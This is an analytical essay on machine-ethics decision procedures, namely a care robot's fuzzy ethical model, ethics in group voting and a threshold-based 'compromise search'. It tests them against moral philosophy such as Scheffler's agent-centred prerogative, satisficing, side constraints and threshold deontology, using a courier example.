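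*fEDM+* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2026) presents a fuzzy decision model with explicit ethical rules. In its example, a care robot's patient, a competent adult, refuses to take her medicine. The robot can accept her refusal, try again later or try again now. It rates the severity of her illness and her mental condition from 0 to 10, and fuzzy logic allows a rating to count as partly medium and partly high. Rules turn these ratings into a level of risk, and the risk into an action. Each rule has a certainty factor between 0 and 1 and is labelled with at least one principle, so the robot can report how much each principle contributed to its decision.

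The patient's wishes count only under the principle of autonomy, not as a separate preference ordering. A conflict between what she wants and what is good for her therefore becomes a conflict between principles.

To test the model, Dyoub and Lisi wrote down what a patient advocate, a clinician and a hospital ethics board would expect. They count a decision as valid if it is close enough to at least one of these views. In their example, the risk is 63.1 per cent and the robot recommends trying again now. The clinician agrees, because they favour immediate action when the risk is 60 per cent or more. The board favours it only above 70 per cent and the advocate only above 80, so both would try later.

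The recommendation fails all three tests. It scores 0.81 with the clinician, who requires 0.85, and 0.49 with the other two, who require 0.75 and 0.80. In response, Dyoub and Lisi suggest higher certainty factors for both trying now and trying later. This raises the scores because their formula defines the score as how strongly the robot recommends the action the person expects. A robot that recommended all three actions as strongly as possible would satisfy everyone on this measure. The model also has to match the person's ranking of the principles, but that does not make the advice clearer.

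Another repair seems to contain an error. In a low-risk case, the robot's support for accepting the refusal is 0.64, and the advocate requires more than 0.70. Raising one certainty factor increases the support to 0.72. But both figures omit the 0.88 certainty factor of the rule that leads from low risk to acceptance. With it, the support is 0.56 before the change and 0.63 after, which is still below the threshold.

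Dyoub and Lisi suggest using the model to check the output of other systems, including language models, and block whatever exceeds an acceptable risk. They acknowledge that experts have to write the rules by hand and that the number of rules can grow very quickly. The model's main advantage over a learned slider is its explanations, which let someone who disagrees with the robot find the rule responsible and argue about it.

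### Where ethics enters a group decision

A group making a decision could apply ethical principles in each member's ranking, in the voting rule or as a check on the result. Greene and colleagues ask whether the group could treat its principles as the preferences of an extra member, a "dummy agent", or should handle them differently.

Suppose two couriers with identical preferences share the van, and the group adds up ranks with ethics as a third voter. Fast-short-night wins with a sum of 8, ahead of 9 for fast-short-day and 13 for the ethical optimum. With one courier, the ethical vote was enough for a tie. Each new member weakens the ethical vote, although speeding past a school is no more acceptable when more people want to do it. The group could give ethics more votes as it grows, but would have to decide how many.

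The members could instead each make their own ranking ethical before voting, but this doesn't guarantee an ethical result. Suppose the option threshold allows up to two features to differ from the ethical optimum, and three members stay within it by proposing fast-long-day, fast-short-night and slow-long-night. If they vote on one feature at a time, fast, long and night each win by two votes to one. The result, fast-long-night, differs from the ethical optimum on all three features and comes last in the ethical ranking.

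Greene and colleagues want to replace ordinary voting with a "fusion" of preferences, values and principles, in which preferences cannot override ethical principles. They do not specify in detail how it would work. One idea comes from research on the brain, which seems to produce both a rule-based and a cost-benefit response to moral dilemmas and then determine which to rely on. In a group, some members could apply simple rules and others could estimate costs and benefits, while the system learns how much weight to give each. Two years later, Rossi and Mattei listed turning this proposal into a working mechanism as an open problem.

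A check on the result is easier to build. The group votes as usual, and a program runs the compromise search on the group's ranking. This guarantees an acceptable outcome for a group of any size, provided that an acceptable option is available and the vote ranks all the options instead of only picking a winner. The group could also delete the unacceptable options before voting. This may produce a different winner than checking the result afterward, because an option's sum of ranks depends on which other options are on the list.

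## Whether stopping short of the ethical best can be justified

When the courier has parcels on board and the option threshold is one feature, the compromise procedure can allow driving fast past a school, because this option differs from the ethical optimum only in speed. According to the one-page abstract of *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, principles should override preferences when the two conflict. Yet the companion abstract with the same title describes a procedure that only checks whether preferences are "close enough" to the principles, and follows the preferences if they are within the thresholds. Rossi's slides outline a stricter arrangement, in which the moral order has priority and preferences decide only where they are consistent with it.

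Whether the milder version is defensible depends partly on what the ethical ordering ranks. If its top option is the decider's duty, every lower option is wrong to some degree, and the thresholds allow the decider to act wrongly. But the top option may instead be *supererogatory*, meaning good but not required, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. A decider who then chooses a lower option may have done nothing wrong.

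An ethical ranking of options doesn't show where duty ends, so defending the thresholds requires a moral theory that explains how far short of the best option a person may stop, and why.

### Giving one's own interests extra weight

Consequentialism, in the form that matters here, requires people to bring about the best available outcome, counting everyone's interests equally. Many philosophers object that this asks too much, because people could then pursue their own projects only as far as those projects served the overall good. Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, answers the objection with an *agent-centred prerogative*, a permission to give one's own interests more weight than other people's. As he later restated the rule, an agent may do the act they prefer unless some alternative meets both of these conditions:

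- It has a better overall outcome when everyone's interests count equally.
- Doing the preferred act instead would cost other people more than M times what the alternative would cost the agent.

M is a fixed number. If it is 1, the rule is ordinary consequentialism, and if it has no limit, the rule is egoism.

To apply this to the courier with parcels, suppose that fast driving harms other people by 5 and night driving by 4, as in the earlier penalties. Suppose also that the courier loses 2 by driving slowly and 1 by driving in the daytime. Both sides prefer the short route, so only four trips matter.

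| Trip by the short route | Loss to others | Loss to the courier |
|---|---|---|
| fast, night | 9 | 0 |
| fast, day | 5 | 1 |
| slow, night | 4 | 2 |
| slow, day | 0 | 3 |

Let M be 3. By day, driving fast instead of slowly leaves others 5 worse off and the courier 2 better off. Since 5 is less than 3 × 2, the courier may drive fast by day. Moving the fast trip to the night leaves others another 4 worse off and the courier another 1 better off. Since 4 is more than 3 × 1, the courier may not do that. The courier's favourite permitted trip is therefore fast-short-day. It would be slow-short-day if M were below 2.5, and fast-short-night if M were 4 or more.

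The rule has to compare the preferred act with every ethically better alternative, not just the best one. Compared only with slow-short-day, the fast trip at night is 9 worse for others and 3 better for the courier, which just passes. The courier could then combine speeding, which passes by itself, with a night drive whose benefit to the courier doesn't justify the harm to others. The option threshold compares every option only with the ethical optimum, so it cannot be used to detect such bundles.

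Suppose a second courier ranks the trips identically but has half as much at stake, losing 1 by driving slowly and 0.5 by driving in the daytime. If this courier drives fast by day, others still lose 5, which is more than 3 × 1, so the courier has to drive slowly. The two couriers have the same preference ordering and face the same ethical ordering, but Scheffler's rule gives different results for them because they would lose different amounts. The compromise procedure uses only the orderings, so it must give both couriers the same result. Adjusting its two thresholds would not change this, because neither measures what the decider would lose.

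A designer who knew the losses could apply the rule directly. In this example, a weighted blend that gives preference a weight of 0.75, or M/(M + 1), also picks the courier's favourite permitted trip. Unlike the blend, which selects one trip, the prerogative always permits the courier to choose slow-short-day instead and do more than morality requires.

Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, notes that the prerogative covers everything the agent naturally wants, including another person's well-being at the expense of the general good. A courier who speeds to get home to a sick child can count the child's need as a concern of their own. Scheffler also suggests a limit that depends on the agent's past actions. Someone who makes a promise ordinarily gives up the extra weight on their own concerns in that matter, and may break the promise only if that serves the general interest.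 A courier who had promised the residents quiet nights could no longer cite their own convenience. An option threshold would give this courier the same latitude as one who had promised nothing.

Scheffler rejects a simpler kind of prerogative that resembles the procedure's first test. It would require people to do what is best for, say, half the time and let them do anything for the other half. He objects that this would divide each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, with nothing to restrain the egoist. The ordering threshold also lacks restraint, because deciders who pass the first test face no further checks.

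### Harming others for gain

The prerogative depends only on how much other people lose, not on whether the agent caused the loss. Kagan (1984) objects to this in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* Most people think they need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, so M must be large enough to let them keep the money. But an M that large also seems to let a man kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000.

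Scheffler replies that the agent's sacrifices in the two cases are not equal. A typical murderer would suffer fear, shame and perhaps prison, so forgoing the inheritance is a much smaller sacrifice for him than paying $10,000 out of his own pocket. This reply works for most people, but a man who could kill without qualms or getting caught might still be permitted to do it. Scheffler adds that a general practice of killing for profit would be disastrous in a way that a general failure to make large donations is not. He admits it is unclear how this could count against a single killing under a rule that assesses acts one at a time.

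He therefore considers a *no-harm* version of the prerogative, which lets people favour their own interests only if they do not harm others in pursuit of a less than optimal outcome. One practical reason for drawing the line there is that people can learn and obey prohibitions on harming more easily than requirements to prevent harm, and such prohibitions fit our ordinary sense of what a person is responsible for. Scheffler doesn't claim that this reason is conclusive, but the no-harm version gives a much more believable result in the uncle's case.

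The no-harm version of the prerogative is the most plausible one, but it gives the compromise procedure little support in the cases that motivated it. The designers' examples include driving too fast and running over animals, and the courier wakes residents and endangers pedestrians. In each case the decider does harm, or at least risks it, rather than merely failing to help. This version would fit better if the conflict were over how much of one's own time or money to give away.

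Kagan also doubts that Scheffler has justified any prerogative. People care about their own projects out of proportion to the projects' impartial value, but this alone cannot show that morality should let them act accordingly. He suggests two ways to fill the gap. Perhaps a moral requirement has to be one that people can feel motivated to follow, or perhaps commitments and close relationships are valuable and need some freedom from impartial demands. He isn't sure that either idea works. The second would also give some weight to a courier's wish to be home for dinner with the family but very little to a liking for speed, and a preference ordering does not include that distinction.

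A fixed ratio may also be the wrong form for the permission. If M is 3, a person would have to give up their life whenever that was the only way to save four others. Scheffler leaves open whether some sacrifices are too great for morality ever to demand. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) raises a further objection to his account and proposes a permission that sets no fixed proportion between the agent's loss and the value at stake.

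### Doing well enough

Another way to make consequentialism less demanding is to require an outcome that is good enough instead of the best one. Michael Slote defended this view, *satisficing consequentialism*, in 1984. In one of his examples, a poor family's car breaks down outside a resort hotel. The manager offers them a free cabin that meets their needs, without searching the vacancies for the best one, and seems to have acted rightly.

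Hurka's *Satisficing and Substantive Values* distinguishes two meanings of "good enough". *Absolute-level* satisficing requires an outcome above a fixed level of goodness, while *comparative* satisficing requires one reasonably close to the best available to the agent. The option threshold is comparative, at least if the designer finds a new optimum when circumstances rule out the old one. If the depot opened only at night, a fixed standard that excluded all night driving would leave the courier without an acceptable trip, whereas a comparative standard would accept slow-short-night because the courier could do no better. But if every available trip were harmless, only a comparative standard could reject one of them for being less good than the rest.

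According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, it is unclear how a consistent consequentialist could have a reason to stop short of the best. Ben Bradley objects that satisficing theories let people prevent good outcomes gratuitously. Suppose ten people are walking out of a burning building, and a theory counts eight survivors as good enough. The theory would then permit someone to lock the door on the last two, even though this would benefit no one.

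The compromise search does better here because it starts from the top of the decider's own ranking. If someone would rather leave the door open, the search reaches that option first and accepts it, because it is also the ethical optimum. More generally, if we measure distance by place in the ethical ranking, the search never rejects an option in favour of one that both rankings put lower. Every ethical shortfall therefore gives the decider something that he or she prefers. (Counting differing features lacks this guarantee, as the courier's reversing alarm showed.)

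This protection fails if the stated preferences aren't real. A standard CP-net requires a strict preference for every feature, so a courier who doesn't care about the hour still has to write down night or day. If the courier happens to write "night", the search may choose a plan that wakes the neighbours for nothing. The designer can prevent this by allowing ties and using the ethical ordering to break them.

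Malice is harder to deal with. If the person at the door wants the last two people to die, locking it satisfies a preference and so is no longer gratuitous by the procedure's standard. Eight survivors still meet the option threshold, so the search accepts locking the door. Scheffler insists that an acceptable prerogative must restrict which projects it protects, and mentions a sadist who earns a living by torturing prisoners. Kagan points out that a simple multiplier imposes no such restriction, and neither does an option threshold. Unless a separate constraint removes cruel options beforehand, the procedure can accept one that meets the threshold because the decider prefers it.

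Chappell (2019), in *Willpower Satisficing*, tries to avoid the problem of gratuitous harm by limiting how much willpower morality can ask of people. Leaving a door open requires no willpower, so the person who locks it has no excuse. Chappell uses an independent theory of blameworthiness to determine what counts as good enough, so the limit does not come from the designer's intuition. Critics reply that basing the standard on effort seems to condone murder by people who would find it extremely hard not to kill. A driver with an overwhelming urge to speed raises the same problem on a smaller scale. But the standard does measure something about the decider's burden, unlike counting features.

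A lower standard may not relieve people much. In *Rethinking Demandingness*, Case argues that satisficing consequentialism is no less demanding than the maximising kind. The option threshold gives some reason to agree, because it limits how far a decider may end up from the ethical optimum but not how much they may have to sacrifice to get that close. One courier might have to give up a second job to come within one feature of the optimum, while another could do so by leaving ten minutes earlier.

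### Constraints that leave no room for a near miss

Many people believe that some acts are wrong even if they produce more good. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treats people's rights as *side constraints*, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. He contrasts this with making the protection of rights a goal, which would permit violating one person's rights to prevent several other violations. Nozick's constraint forbids killing an innocent person even to stop five murderers from each killing a different victim.

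An option threshold is hard to reconcile with a constraint against killing an innocent person. A plan that includes such a killing may differ from the ideal plan in only one feature, but that doesn't make it nearly acceptable. The abstract that calls for principles to override preferences also mentions feasibility constraints and safety regulations, and it makes little sense to accept options that almost meet those either. For example, a driver can't take a van across a bridge if it is one tonne over the weight limit.

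Side constraints have their own well-known difficulty, which Scheffler (1985) describes as an apparent paradox. They sometimes forbid people to bring about the best state of affairs they could, even when breaking the constraint once would mean fewer acts of the kind it forbids.

A more recent version of the paradox concerns what a bystander should hope for. If the one killing would be wrong, the bystander should presumably hope that it doesn't happen, even though five murders will then go ahead. The bystander should also think it far worse if the killing fails to stop the murders than if it succeeds, because five more people die. Together, these judgements imply that six killings are worse than five by at least five lives, which seems excessive for one additional death.

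A defender of side constraints can reply that a constraint limits what the agent may do and doesn't require bystanders to rank the results the same way. This seems reasonable, but it also suggests that a designer who rewrites a constraint as a ranking of outcomes loses part of it.

Someone who believes in side constraints can still accept compromise among the options the constraints permit. Suppose a constraint forbids driving fast with parcels. The designer deletes the four fast trips, and the search with a threshold of 1 then returns slow-short-night. If night driving is inconsiderate but not wrong, the courier has stopped short of the ethical best without violating anyone's rights. The option threshold is probably easiest to defend in this setting, although someone must first decide which principles are constraints.

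### Constraints that give way at a threshold

Nozick left open whether side constraints still hold if keeping them would lead to catastrophe. Threshold deontology makes an exception for such cases. As *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) describes the view, one may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but doing so becomes permissible or even mandatory if enough people are at risk.

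Alexander objects that any such threshold is arbitrary. Why should 1,000 lives justify torture if 999 do not? He thinks thresholds are added to save the theory from counterexamples and do not follow from anything in it. Anthony Ellis criticized thresholds earlier, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*. Oddly, if 999 people were in danger, someone could also lure in one more and thereby gain permission to save all 1,000 by torture. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney makes the arbitrariness objection to a rule that permits an act if the probability that it violates a constraint is below a fixed limit.

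A natural reply is that a boundary can be vague without being arbitrary. Nobody can name the exact temperature at which a day becomes hot, but some days are clearly hot and others clearly aren't. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, a chapter in a 2018 book about Alexander's work, connects the charge of arbitrariness to a more basic question about how stringent obligations are. If an obligation has great but finite strength, the threshold is the point at which the reasons against it become stronger, so nobody has to choose a number separately. Cook, in a thesis at Arizona State University, also defends moderate deontology, another name for threshold deontology, against the charge that any threshold would be arbitrary.

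These replies help the option threshold only if its distance reflects the strength of the principles. With weights of 5 for speeding and 4 for night driving, a designer can argue that one obligation is more stringent than the other. If each counts as one feature, the designer has no basis for that argument. The ordering threshold is harder to defend because it measures how the decider ranks all the options, including those nobody will choose, and a person's sound views on other matters do not weaken their obligation.

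The exact number also matters more for the ordering threshold than for the option threshold, though someone has to choose both. For example, the driver with an O-CPD of 0.124 has a favourite with the ethically wrong value on seven of ten features. If the option threshold is 1, an ordering threshold of 0.13 lets the driver keep all seven wrong values, while one of 0.12 requires the search, which leaves only one. Raising the option threshold by one feature adds at most one wrong value.

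Threshold deontology also differs in its reason for allowing exceptions. Under it, a person may break a constraint to save many others from disaster, but not for convenience. The compromise procedure permits small departures because the decider wants them, even if nobody else benefits. A threshold deontologist could accept speeding to deliver urgent medicines, where a patient's life may depend on it, but not speeding to deliver the parcels.

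### Compromise between people and compromise with oneself

People with opposed moral views often have to settle on something that neither side thinks is right. Martin Benjamin argues in *Splitting the Difference* (1990) that they can do this without losing their integrity when the facts are uncertain, the moral questions are complex, they have to keep working together, and the decision cannot be postponed. Someone in this position may be committed both to a moral view and to living with others who reject it. A compromise can then fit that person's commitments as a whole better than refusing would.

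Simon May (2005) argues that moral disagreement by itself gives people only pragmatic reasons to compromise, such as avoiding a worse result. Daniel Weinstock (2013) replies that there are also principled reasons, including respect for other people given that we may be mistaken ourselves.

None of this transfers easily to a courier deciding alone whether to speed. The courier is weighing duty against personal wishes, not against another person's moral view, and may not even believe that speeding is right. The courier may still be uncertain about the facts or about ethics. That uncertainty is a reason to reconsider what duty requires, but it doesn't justify doing only half of a duty the courier has no doubts about.

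When a procedure finds a compromise by search, the people it burdens haven't agreed to it. Suppose a courier instead negotiates with residents, who accept two night deliveries a week in return for slow driving. The residents have given up their claim to quiet on those two nights, which changes what the courier may do. A search might select the same trips, but without the residents' consent.

Rossi's slides treat combining one agent's moral order and preferences separately from merging the orderings of several agents. The distinction matters when a parent supplies the principles and a child supplies the preferences. A parent may give way over bedtime out of respect for the child's growing judgement, which is close to the kind of reason Benjamin and Weinstock have in mind. But such respect can't justify concessions that burden a third person, such as a neighbour the child keeps awake.

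Avishai Margalit argues in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010) that people must never agree to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one that practises cruelty and humiliation, whatever they would gain in return. A measure of distance from an ideal cannot express this prohibition, so a designer would have to remove the prohibited options before the search begins.

Even a justified compromise may involve a wrong. *On Compromise and Being Compromised* (Chiara Lepora, 2012) examines how people who concede a matter of principle take part in something wrong by their own standards, although conceding may be right on balance. The compromise search does not record this wrong, because it accepts any option within the threshold just as it would accept the ethical optimum. A program that recommends fast-short-day could also report to the courier that the speed is still ethically wrong.
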